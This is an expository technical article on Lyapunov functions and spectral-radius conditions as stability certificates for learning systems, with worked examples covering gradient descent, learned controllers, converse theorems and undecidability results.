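# Lyapunov functions and spectral radius conditions as safety certificates for learning systems

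## What is being certified: states, update rules and kinds of stability

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, often compared to energy, that falls at every step of a process until the process comes to rest. The spectral radius is a number computed from a matrix; near a resting point, it measures how small disturbances grow or shrink in the long run. Researchers use both to prove that a process settles down without having to simulate it from every possible start. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced Lyapunov functions in his 1892 doctoral thesis, and control engineers adopted them widely during the Cold War for aerospace guidance. Machine-learning researchers now apply both tools to training runs, recurrent networks, learned controllers and groups of AI agents, and some papers present the proofs as guarantees of safety or alignment. How much such a guarantee shows about safety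 depends first on which process the proof describes and which of several meanings of "settles down" it establishes.

### States, steps and fixed points

The state of a process is the list of numbers that the process updates. The update map F turns the present state into the next one, xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ). A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state. A fixed point is a state x* that the map does not change, so F(x*) = x*.

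The map x → x², for example, has two fixed points, 0 and 1. A trajectory that starts at 0.9 continues 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and approaches 0, while one that starts at 1.1 continues 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and grows without limit. Every trajectory that starts strictly between −1 and 1 converges to 0, so that interval is the region of attraction of 0. The interval with −1 and 1 included is an invariant set, meaning that trajectories starting there never leave, but not all of them converge to 0, since one that starts at 1 stays at 1.

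For a process in continuous time, a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the velocity at each state. Its flow is the function that maps a starting state and an elapsed time to the resulting state. A fixed point x* of the flow is a state with zero velocity, f(x*) = 0. Authors usually shift the coordinates so that the fixed point of interest is at the origin and ‖x‖ is the distance from it.

### Stable, attracting, or both

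Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, define stability and asymptotic stability for processes that move in steps. Separating out attraction, and adding a rate, gives four properties of a fixed point at the origin:

- It is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖ < δ implies ‖xₜ‖ < ε at every later step. Trajectories that start near enough stay near.
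- It is attracting if every trajectory that starts within some fixed distance converges to it eventually.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attracting.
- It is exponentially stable if there are constants C and r, with r below 1, such that ‖xₜ‖ ≤ C rᵗ ‖x₀‖ for every start near enough. This implies asymptotic stability and puts a rate on it.

The map x → −x is stable at 0 but not attracting, since the state keeps flipping sign without getting closer to 0. The map x → x − x³ is asymptotically stable at 0 but not exponentially stable, because halving the distance to 0 takes longer each time. Starting from 0.1, the first halving takes about 150 steps and the second about 600.

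Attraction without stability is harder to picture. *Learning advanced mathematical computations from examples* (2020), a paper on neural networks that predict properties of differential equations, introduces the gap between attraction and asymptotic stability with the words "counter intuitive as it may seem". Bielefeld University's *Optimisation and Dynamics (SS 2015)* (2015) gives an example that can be followed by hand. The state is a point in the plane with distance r from the origin and angle θ between 0 and 2π. Each step replaces r with √r and θ with √(2πθ). Repeating this step moves r towards 1 and any positive θ towards 2π, which is the same direction as angle 0. So every trajectory starting away from the origin converges to the point with r = 1 and θ = 0.

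A state that starts on the unit circle at θ = 0.01 is 0.01 units from that fixed point. Its next angles are 0.25, 1.25, 2.81, 4.20 and 5.14. After three steps it is 1.97 units away, almost at the far side of the circle, and it reaches the fixed point only by going all the way round.

Starting closer to the fixed point does not keep the state near it. Let θ = 2πu, so that each step takes u to √u, and suppose 0 < u < ¼ at the start. The first value of u to reach ¼ is the square root of a number below ¼, so it is below ½. The angle at that step is therefore between 90 and 180 degrees, which puts the state at least √2 from the fixed point. So no δ works for ε = 1.

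The same Bielefeld notes prove that an attracting fixed point of a continuous map of the real line is always stable, so the effect needs at least two numbers in the state. It also occurs in continuous time. *Asymptotic Stability for Humans* (Boisgérault, 2022) gives the equations of Vinograd's 1957 system, whose origin is attractive but not stable. *An Example of Contrasting Combination to Stability and Instability Properties* (Bondarev, 2022) constructs systems in even-dimensional spaces in which every nonzero solution tends to zero but, at least once, moves a fixed distance away from it.

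Boisgérault proposes a definition of asymptotic stability that requires a whole small ball of starting states to shrink onto the fixed point together, whereas attraction only requires each start to converge eventually, at its own rate. In the Bielefeld example, at any given step, some state that started arbitrarily close to the fixed point is still on the far side of the circle. The difference matters for safety because a robot arm whose rest position is only attracting may swing across the room after the lightest touch before it returns to rest.

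### Eigenvalues, spectral radius and spectral norm

Linear maps are the easiest to analyse. They have the form xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ for a fixed matrix A, so xₜ = Aᵗx₀. An eigenvector v of A is a direction that A only rescales, and its eigenvalue μ is the scale factor, so Av = μv. A complex eigenvalue indicates rotation, and its absolute value still gives the growth factor per step.

The matrix A with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.8) multiplies vectors along (1, 0) by 0.5 and vectors along (10, 1) by 0.8. These two factors are its eigenvalues. The spectral radius, written ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, which is 0.8 here. Bof and colleagues state that repeatedly applying a linear map makes every starting point converge to the origin exactly when all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, so every starting point converges under A.

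The state does not shrink steadily toward the origin. Starting from (0, 1), which has length 1, its length over the next five steps is 3.10, 3.95, 3.90, 3.50 and 2.98, and it first drops below 1 at the eleventh step. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector in one step, is about 3.14 here. The spectral radius determines only the long-run rate, and it can differ greatly from the spectral norm unless the matrix has special structure. For symmetric matrices, the two are equal. The origin is still stable in this example because the state's length never exceeds about 4 times its starting value, so a state that starts within about ε/4 of the origin stays within ε.

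Most maps in machine learning are nonlinear, but near a fixed point x*, a smooth map F acts almost linearly on a small displacement d: F(x* + d) ≈ x* + Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of F at x*. For the squaring map, the Jacobian is 2x, which is 0 at the fixed point 0 and 2 at the fixed point 1. These values match the behavior of the trajectories. By a general theorem, if the spectral radius ρ(J) is less than 1, the fixed point is asymptotically stable for starts close enough to it.

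### Gradient descent on one weight

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error. Gradient descent does this by steps against the slope, w → w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. The simplest loss with a minimum is L(x) = ½λx², where λ is the curvature. Its slope is λx, so the update is

x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x,

and after t steps xₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ x₀. Everything depends on the product ηλ.

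| ηλ | Multiplier | From x = 1, after ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 2.59 (λ is negative, so 0 is a hilltop) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, reached in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.001, with the sign alternating on the way |
| 2 | −1 | 1, flipping between 1 and −1 forever |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 2.59, with the sign alternating and the size growing |

From any nonzero start, x converges to 0 exactly when |1 − ηλ| < 1, that is, when 0 < ηλ < 2. For a fixed learning rate η, the curvature λ must stay below 2/η.

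With many weights, the curvature becomes the Hessian, a matrix H of second derivatives, and the Jacobian of the update is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of H gives a multiplier 1 − ηλᵢ, so the direction with the largest curvature limits η for every direction. With curvatures of 1 and 100, η must stay below 0.02, so the distance to the minimum along the flatter direction shrinks by less than 2% a step. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) call the largest Hessian eigenvalue the sharpness. They show that in real networks the sharpness repeatedly rises above 2/η and falls back, which cannot happen with a purely quadratic loss.

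The threshold exists only because gradient descent moves in finite steps. Gradient flow, its continuous-time counterpart, follows dx/dt = −λx, and its solution e^(−λt)x₀ converges for every positive λ. With λ = 100 and η = 0.03, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by −2 and so quadruples the loss, while gradient flow over the same 0.03 units of time shrinks x to a twentieth of its value. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes gradient flow as the model researchers largely use for gradient descent in deep learning. A convergence proof for gradient flow therefore needs a further argument about step size before it applies to gradient descent.

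### Four processes in one learning system

The phrase "the system is stable" is ambiguous for a learning system, because several processes go on in it, each with its own state.

In training, the state is the weights and whatever the optimiser stores between steps, and the update map is the optimiser. When there are billions of weights, analysts often study a simplified model of training instead. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) analyses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models, using a simplified model whose state is a single number. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, three language models satisfied the simplified model's stability condition throughout training. The paper also tracks the entropy of each language model's output and its drift from a reference model to assess whether one number still describes the run faithfully, an empirical question that the stability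 condition does not settle.

The process can also be computation inside a network. A looped language model applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its hidden activations. Those activations are the state, and the weights stay fixed while the loop runs. *Parcae* (2026) treats such a model as a dynamical system and constrains some of its parameters to keep the activations from growing without limit. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) studies the same recurrence and separates the questions of whether the activations stay bounded, whether a fixed point attracts nearby states, and whether the model gets its task right after a given number of loops. It also distinguishes the spectral radius of the part of the update that carries the old state forward, which Parcae's design keeps below 1, from that of the full Jacobian, which is generally larger.

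A trained controller, or policy, π reads a physical state x, such as a robot's position and speed, and chooses an action π(x). The machine and the policy form a closed loop with the update map x ↦ F(x, π(x)). *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines stability for this closed loop. Running the same policy on a heavier robot changes F, so the new system needs its own stability proof.

The last process runs across whole models. A developer may train a model partly on text that an earlier model wrote, then train the next model partly on the new model's text. The state is the model at each generation, and each step includes a full training run. Several models may also pass messages to one another, and the state is then whatever carries over from one round to the next.

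A proof about one of these processes does not by itself establish anything about the others. Training and control are the clearest case. Consider a machine whose state obeys xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, which drifts away from 0 without control, and a controller u = −wx with one weight w. The closed loop multiplies x by 1.2 − w at each step. Suppose the training loss is ½(w − 0.1)², which favours weak control. With a learning rate of 0.5, training is exponentially stable and w converges to 0.1. The resulting controller multiplies x by 1.1 at each step, so the state grows without bound from any nonzero start. With a learning rate of 3, training diverges from w = 1, yet a controller with w fixed at 1 shrinks x fivefold per step.

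The problem also arises outside toy cases. *MAD* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning under stability constraints, points out that a randomly initialised policy may make the closed loop unstable, and that a partly trained policy may do the same and disrupt learning. It therefore searches only among policies that keep the loop stable. This guarantees that the loop is stable at every stage of training, but not that training converges.

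### What a certificate consists of

In *Certificates in AI*, Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2025) describe systems that produce a result along with a certificate that others can check to decide whether to trust the result. For a dynamical process, a certificate has four parts: a system, a region of states, a list of premises, and a conclusion that follows from the premises by a theorem. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the verification of robot policies in much the same way, as showing that a given controller in a given environment produces only trajectories that meet a specification, for every initial state in some set.

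*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) works through a complete case in which a language model proposes the certificate and software checks it. The system is a two-dimensional differential equation with an explicit feedback law. Trajectories start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The proposed certificate is a barrier function, a function whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. Here it is W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside.

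The theorem has four premises. The feedback law must respect the limits on the controls. W must be at least zero at every permitted start and negative at every unsafe state. Wherever W equals zero, which is on the circle, the motion must make W increase, so that trajectories move into the region where W is positive. If all four premises hold, no trajectory from a permitted start ever enters the unsafe disc.

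Automatic solvers confirmed the first three premises. The last contains a cosine, and the only applicable solver did not finish within its 30-second limit. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, then showed that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. Cao and colleagues test each candidate on sampled states beforehand, but only to discard bad ones quickly, since a finite sample cannot cover a continuous region.

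The conclusion holds only for that equation with that feedback law. It does not cover a real machine with different friction, which obeys a different equation. It also does not establish convergence to the origin, because no premise concerns convergence. If one of the premises had failed, the system might still have been safe, and some other W might have proved it. This is why the pipeline responds to a failed candidate by proposing another.

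## Lyapunov functions: the theorem and the work each premise does

A Lyapunov function proves convergence, unlike the barrier function in the LLM2Cert example. The proof is short and uses each premise at an identifiable step, so one can see which step fails when a premise is false.

### The direct method and its proof

Let F be a continuous map with a fixed point at the origin, and let V be a continuous function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose someone has checked two conditions on a region D around the origin:

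- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in D.
- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in D other than 0.

Then the origin is asymptotically stable. If the second condition holds only with ≤, the origin is stable, but trajectories need not converge to it. Engineers call this Lyapunov's direct method because it uses the formulas for F and V without computing trajectories.

The proof of stability starts from a radius ε small enough that the closed ball of radius ε lies in D. Since F is continuous and F(0) = 0, there is a smaller radius s such that every state within s of the origin moves to a state within ε. On the closed shell between s and ε, V has a positive minimum m. If a state is within s and has V below m, its successor is within ε and still has V below m, so the successor cannot be in the shell and must be within s. The same argument applies at every later step. Every starting state close enough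 to the origin has V below m, because V is continuous and V(0) = 0.

Bof and colleagues' proof uses a single sphere instead of the shell used here. This leaves a gap in their proof, because a process that moves in steps can cross the sphere without landing on it.

For convergence, V falls at every step and never goes below 0, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would have to stay at least some distance d from the origin, because V is close to 0 near the origin. On the closed shell between radii d and s, the drop V(x) − V(F(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum γ. V would then lose at least γ at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and the state converges to the origin.

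In continuous time, with dx/dt = f(x), the second condition becomes dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. This expression follows from the chain rule, so checking the condition doesn't require solving the differential equation. The single sphere is enough because a continuous trajectory cannot jump over it. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) states a more general form of the theorem that also covers equations in which f depends on time.

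### Level sets and the region of attraction

The theorem so far covers trajectories that start "near enough" to the origin. Level sets of V specify how near. If the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is bounded and lies entirely inside D, a trajectory that starts in the set stays there, because V decreases along trajectories, and the convergence argument applies to the whole trajectory. The set is therefore invariant and gives an inner estimate of the region of attraction.

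The whole level set has to fit inside D, because a trajectory can leave D even if V falls at the starting state. For example, let V = x² and F(x) = x(1 + x)/2, which has fixed points at 0 and 1. V falls whenever −3 < x < 1 and x ≠ 0. From a start at −2.5, V drops from 6.25 to about 3.5, but the new state is 1.875, which is outside that interval, and the trajectory then grows without limit.

The largest symmetric interval that fits is (−1, 1), so V = x² certifies only that interval. The true region of attraction is (−2, 1). Starting points between −2 and −1 also converge to 0, but V = x² does not prove it. A better choice of V could certify more of the region.

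### Solving for V when the map is linear

For a linear map xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ, a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx is always enough. Here P is a symmetric matrix, and V changes by xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x in one step. So one picks a positive definite matrix Q, meaning a symmetric matrix with xᵀQx > 0 for every x ≠ 0, and solves

AᵀPA − P = −Q

for P. The equation is linear in the entries of P. Bof and colleagues prove that it has a positive definite solution exactly when the spectral radius of A is below 1.

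Take the matrix from the previous section, with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.8), and let Q be the identity. If P has rows (a, b) and (b, c), the equation becomes

0.25a − a = −1
1.5a + 0.4b − b = 0
9a + 4.8b + 0.64c − c = −1

which gives a = 4/3, b = 10/3 and c ≈ 80.56. P is positive definite, since a and the determinant ac − b² ≈ 96.3 are both positive.

| Step | State | Length | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
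| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 80.56 |
| 1 | (3, 0.8) | 3.10 | 79.56 |
| 2 | (3.9, 0.64) | 3.95 | 69.92 |
| 3 | (3.87, 0.51) | 3.90 | 54.30 |
| 4 | (3.47, 0.41) | 3.50 | 39.06 |

V falls at every step, even while the state's length grows. With Q equal to the identity, V drops at each step by the squared length of the current state. V(x) is therefore the sum of the squared lengths over the whole future trajectory, which is why it starts at 80.56 for a state of length 1.

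The certificate also bounds the overshoot. The eigenvalues of P are about 1.19 and 80.7, so the state vector can never grow beyond √(80.7/1.19) ≈ 8.2 times its starting length. This bound is loose, since the true maximum is about 4 times the starting length.

### Removing the premises one at a time

The theorem fails without positivity. For the map x → 2x, the function V = −x² is zero at the origin and decreases at every step from any nonzero starting point, while the state grows without bound.

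**Continuity of the map.** Let F(x) = (1 + x)/2 for x above 1 and F(x) = x/2 for x at or below 1. The origin is a fixed point, and V = |x| falls at every step from every other state. But the trajectory from 2 goes through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and converges to 1, which is not a fixed point, since F(1) = 0.5. The proof fails at the step that finds a minimum drop γ, because the drop just above 1 is (x − 1)/2, which is positive but has no positive minimum. Testing V on sampled states would not reveal the problem, because V falls at every one of them.

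Maps with jumps arise in practice, for example from rounding or from switching between rules. Kellett reports that stability still follows without continuity of the map if V is continuous, lies between two suitable functions of the distance, and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. The example doesn't meet this stronger condition, since at x = 1.001 V shrinks by only 0.05%.

**Bounded level sets.** If V falls everywhere, it is tempting to conclude that every trajectory converges. A standard textbook counterexample is the system

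dx₁/dt = −6x₁/u² + 2x₂,  dx₂/dt = −2(x₁ + x₂)/u²,  with u = 1 + x₁²

and the function V = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂². The cross terms cancel and leave dV/dt = −12x₁²/u⁴ − 4x₂²/u², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But from (3, 2), x₁ increases forever while x₂ never drops below 1.9. V starts at 4.9, falls the whole time, and levels off above 4.6.

The first term of V never exceeds 1, however large x₁ becomes, so the state can move arbitrarily far from the origin while V stays bounded. Level sets with c below 1 are bounded, and trajectories that start inside them converge to the origin. For V to guarantee convergence from every starting point, it must grow without limit as the state moves away from the origin in any direction. Kellett credits this condition, called radial unboundedness, to Barbashin and Krasovskii.

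The theorem also assumes **a rule that does not change over time**. If gradient descent on ½x² uses the learning rate 1/(t + 2)² at step t, the update is x → (1 − 1/(t + 2)²)x, and V = x² falls at every step. But from x = 1 the states are 0.75, 0.667, 0.625, and they converge to 0.5, not to the minimum at 0. There is again no minimum drop γ, because the drop at any given state shrinks toward 0 as t grows. For a changing rule, the theorem needs a lower bound on the drop that depends on the state but not on the time.

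The theorem needs **strict decrease** to guarantee convergence. With ≤ in place of <, it guarantees only stability. For example, a rotation of the plane keeps V = ‖x‖² constant, and its trajectories circle forever. In many systems, however, V stays constant briefly and then falls again. The map (x₁, x₂) → (x₂, −x₁/2) takes (0, 1) to (1, 0), then to (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0), so ‖x‖² takes the values 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25.

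LaSalle's invariance principle covers such cases. Suppose trajectories stay in a closed, bounded set on which V never increases, and let E be the states in that set where V does not change in one step. Then every trajectory approaches the largest invariant set inside E. In the example, E is the line x₁ = 0. The map takes a state (0, x₂) to (x₂, 0), which is off that line unless x₂ = 0. The largest invariant set in E is therefore the origin, and every trajectory converges to it.

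As Bof and colleagues point out, LaSalle's invariance principle does not require V to be positive, and the limit can be a whole set of fixed points. In that case the principle proves convergence to the set, but not to any one point in it. The principle gives no convergence rate, and it requires both the map and V to be continuous, as *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2017) assumes.

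### Disturbances that never stop

Real processes receive noise at every step, so xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ) + wₜ. If the noise does not fade, the state generally cannot converge to the fixed point. At best, it enters a neighbourhood of the fixed point and stays there.

Suppose V still shrinks by a factor a < 1 per step apart from a contribution from the noise, so that V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ aV(xₜ) + b‖wₜ‖. If the noise never exceeds w̄, applying this inequality repeatedly gives

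V(xₜ) ≤ aᵗV(x₀) + b w̄/(1 − a).

The first term depends on the starting state and decays to zero. The second sets a radius that depends only on the size of the noise and the contraction rate. For x → 0.8x + w with noise up to 0.1, the radius is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 makes the state converge to exactly 0.5. With 0.99 in place of 0.8, the radius is 10.

The control theorist Eduardo Sontag called the general property input-to-state stability. It means that the distance from the fixed point is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and decays with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero as that disturbance does. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it needs a separate, probabilistic argument.

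Asymptotic stability without noise does not imply this property, as the squaring map x → x² shows. A trajectory that starts at the fixed point 0 settles near 0.28 under a constant disturbance of 0.2, but under a disturbance of 0.3 it climbs past 1 after ten steps and diverges. For this map, 0.25 is the largest disturbance that leaves some interval around 0 invariant.

Global stability does not imply it either. Every solution of dx/dt = −x + xu converges to 0 when u = 0, but nonzero solutions grow exponentially if u stays at 2.

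### Does a stable system always have a Lyapunov function?

Converse theorems run in the reverse direction, from stability to the existence of V. In 1949 José Luis Massera proved one for asymptotic stability in continuous time. He defined V(x) as the integral of a suitably chosen function of the distance to the fixed point, taken over the whole future trajectory from x. This integral is the continuous counterpart of the sum of squared lengths in the linear example.

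Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera then proved that V can be infinitely differentiable even when f is only continuous. Kellett notes that they submitted their papers within two months of each other in 1955. A related theorem by Vladimir Zubov gives a V that approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction, so in principle it recovers the whole region rather than just an inner estimate.

These theorems guarantee that a certificate exists for every asymptotically stable system of the kinds they cover. But computing Massera's V requires knowing the system's trajectories, and the direct method was attractive because it avoids them. In practice people search for V within a convenient family of functions, which may not contain a valid one.

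Polynomials are the most common such family. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function*, gave a strikingly simple system for which every polynomial fails:

dx/dt = −x + xy,  dy/dt = −y.

The function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. If s = x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1, then dV/dt = −2(y² − sy + s), which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

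Before converging, though, x can grow enormously. From (10, 10), x climbs to about 8,100 by time 2.3, when y has come down to 1. In general, a trajectory from (k, k) passes through (eᵏ⁻¹, 1). The proof in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), Ahmadi's doctoral thesis, compares a candidate V at two such points. If V is a polynomial, V(k, k) grows at most like a power of k, while V(eᵏ⁻¹, 1) grows exponentially. For large k the second value exceeds the first, so V has risen along the trajectory. (If V happens not to depend on x at height y = 1, the same argument works at another height.)

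Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, showed that no ratio of polynomials works for this system either. The obstacle is only global, however, because the system is almost linear near the origin and a quadratic V certifies a small region there.

Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a system where polynomials fail even locally, using a language model to discover it and Lean to check the proof. It is homogeneous of degree three, meaning that doubling the state multiplies the velocity by eight. In polar coordinates it reads

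dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ),  dθ/dt = r².

As the state circles the origin, its distance from the origin grows by a factor of about 34 in one sector and shrinks by more in the next, so each half turn multiplies it by e^(−π), or about 0.04. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) decreases along every nonzero trajectory, which proves global stability. If a polynomial of any degree satisfied both the positivity and decrease conditions, a certain Fourier coefficient would have to be below 2, but it is 5/2 for this system, so no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. This counterexample disproved the conjecture that stable homogeneous systems, unlike stable systems in general, always have a polynomial certificate.

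Even when a polynomial V exists, finding it can be hard. The usual software looks for a V such that both V and −dV/dt are sums of squares of polynomials, which guarantees that neither is negative. Solvers can search for such a V efficiently once its degree is fixed. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) gives a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but none of that degree that passes the sums-of-squares test. It also shows that, for any degree, there is a stable cubic system in two variables with no polynomial Lyapunov function of that degree or lower. So a failed search up to degree 20, for example, is not evidence of instability.

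### Can an algorithm decide stability?

Deciding whether a system is stable can be hard even if we don't need to find V. For linear systems, solving the Lyapunov equation gives the answer in polynomial time. Exponential stability near a fixed point is just as easy to decide, because it depends only on the linear part. But Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems, so no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

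The proof turns a logic puzzle into a differential equation. Given a list of clauses with three entries each, the puzzle is to assign true or false to the variables so that every clause has exactly one true entry. The proof constructs a polynomial that is never negative and equals zero only at a solution of the puzzle, then uses one extra variable to convert it into a homogeneous quartic V. The differential equation is the gradient flow on V, dx/dt = −∇V(x).

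If the puzzle has no solution, V is positive everywhere except the origin, so it is a Lyapunov function for the flow and every trajectory converges to the origin. If the puzzle has a solution, V is also zero at some other point. That point is a minimum, so the gradient there is zero and a trajectory that starts there never moves. Deciding whether the flow is stable therefore decides whether the puzzle has a solution. Ahmadi and Parrilo use the same construction to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether all trajectories starting within distance 1 of the origin converge to it, a question a safety engineer might well ask.

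An NP-hard problem may still have a slow algorithm that always works. Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976 whether any algorithm could decide stability for polynomial systems, and later conjectured that none could. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved the conjecture for the kind of stability in which trajectories that start close enough to an equilibrium stay near it, using a proof that AI models found.

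For each input to a simple computer, Korda constructs a polynomial system that simulates the computer, restarting it with a larger step budget each time the budget runs out. Every restart pushes the state further from the origin. If the computer halts on that input, the number of restarts is bounded, so the state's distance from the origin grows by at most a fixed factor and the origin is stable. If it never halts, the growth has no such bound and the origin is unstable. An algorithm that decides whether the origin is stable would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

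Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that the corresponding question for convergence from every starting point is undecidable for homogeneous systems of every odd degree from three upwards, once the number of variables is large enough. They also show that a program can confirm stability whenever it holds. Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved that every asymptotically stable homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials of a particular form, so a program that tests each degree in turn will eventually find a certificate if the system is stable. If the system is not stable, the search runs forever, and there is no general rule for when to stop it.

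Similar limits apply to controllers. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) concerns model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. The paper also credits Korda with observing that stability is undecidable for linear systems controlled by small ReLU networks, which are built from linear maps and the function max(0, x). No algorithm can therefore correctly decide, for every such network, whether the system it controls is stable. Stability can still be proved for individual networks, and designers improve their chances of finding a proof by training the controller and a neural Lyapunov function together, because training can then adjust the controller to make it easier to certify.

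## The spectral radius test at a fixed point

No algorithm can decide stability in general, but in almost every case the spectral radius ρ of the Jacobian at a fixed point determines whether that point is stable.

### The theorem

Let F be a map of finitely many variables that is differentiable at a fixed point x*, and let J be its Jacobian at x*.

- If ρ(J) < 1, x* is exponentially stable.
- If ρ(J) > 1, x* is unstable.
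- If ρ(J) = 1, the Jacobian does not decide the matter.

In the stable case, ρ also gives the rate of convergence. *Inverse Iterations for Phase-Invariant Nonlinear Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), which applies the theorem to an iterative solver, describes ρ as the sharp convergence factor for all starting points sufficiently close to the fixed point. The distance to the fixed point eventually falls tenfold about every 22 steps at ρ = 0.9 and about every 229 steps at ρ = 0.99.

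If x* is unstable, some trajectories starting arbitrarily close to it move a fixed distance away, but they may well settle somewhere else. For example, the map x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ has ρ = 1.5 at 0, and a trajectory starting at 0.01 converges to 1.

A fixed point with ρ = 1 can be stable or unstable. The maps x → x − x³ and x → x + x³ both have slope 1 at 0, but 0 is asymptotically stable only for the first, as described earlier. Every nonzero state moves away from 0 under the second map, though a state starting at 0.1 takes more than 50 steps to pass 1.

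The restriction to finitely many variables matters only for the instability half of the test. Rodrigues and Solà-Morales (2019), in *An example on Lyapunov stability and linearization*, construct an infinite-dimensional map whose fixed point is exponentially stable even though ρ is above 1. Its linear part multiplies each coordinate by a weight and passes the result to the next coordinate. Nonlinear terms cancel some of the weights at regular intervals, so any value passed along the chain soon reaches a zero weight. Closer to the fixed point, the cancelled weights are smaller and further apart, so the nonlinear terms can fade and still keep it stable. This cannot happen in a neural network, because its state has finitely many numbers.

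### Deriving stability from Gelfand's formula

If A is a matrix, ‖Aᵏ‖ is the largest factor by which k steps of A can stretch a vector, and its k-th root is the corresponding average per step. Gelfand's formula gives the limit of that average:

‖Aᵏ‖^(1/k) → ρ(A) as k → ∞.

Convergence can take many iterations to become apparent. For example, the matrix B with rows (0.9, 100) and (0, 0.9) has 0.9 as its only eigenvalue, and its k-th power has rows (0.9ᵏ, 100k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹) and (0, 0.9ᵏ).

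| Steps k | Largest stretch ‖Bᵏ‖ | k-th root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 387 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.295 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.911 |

Suppose ρ(J) < 1. The k-th root of ‖Jᵏ‖ approaches ρ(J) as k grows, so ‖Jᵏ‖ < 1 for some k. (For B, the first such k is 88.) By the chain rule, Jᵏ is the Jacobian at x* of the map that performs k steps of F. Near x*, k steps therefore multiply the distance to x* by at most some q < 1, and the distances at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on shrink geometrically. Each single step multiplies the distance by at most slightly more than ‖J‖, so the distance can grow only by a bounded factor between those steps, and x* is exponentially stable.

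The same conclusion follows from a quadratic Lyapunov function. When ρ(J) < 1, the equation JᵀPJ − P = −I has a positive definite solution P. Put the fixed point at the origin and write F(x) = Jx + h(x), where h(x) becomes negligible compared with x as x approaches 0. For V(x) = xᵀPx,

V(F(x)) − V(x) = −‖x‖² + 2(Jx)ᵀP h(x) + h(x)ᵀP h(x).

Near the origin, the last two terms together are smaller than ½‖x‖², so V falls at every step. Conversely, if some positive definite quadratic V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step near the fixed point, then ρ(J) < 1. The test therefore passes exactly when such a V exists. For x → x − x³, the function x² falls at each step, but only by a fraction of about 2x², which tends to 0 as x approaches 0, so the test does not pass.

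As in the earlier worked example, a Lyapunov function can fall while the state's length grows, because it measures size differently. B shrinks the quantity |x₁| + 10,000|x₂| by at least 9% at every step, because the weight on x₂ is large enough to offset the growth that x₂ causes in x₁. Cătinaş (2009) states in *Estimating the radius of an attraction ball* that ρ never exceeds the matrix norm for any measure of length, and that some measure brings the norm as close to ρ as one likes. But a safety requirement usually comes with its own measure, such as metres or volts, and the state need not shrink at every step in that measure.

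### The region of attraction can be tiny

The theorem guarantees convergence from starting points near the fixed point but does not specify how close they must be. The map x → 0.5x + 5000x³ has ρ = 0.5 at 0, well below 1, yet its iterates converge to 0 only from starting points strictly between its other two fixed points, −0.01 and 0.01. From 0.011, the next states are 0.012, 0.015, 0.025, 0.087 and 3.3.

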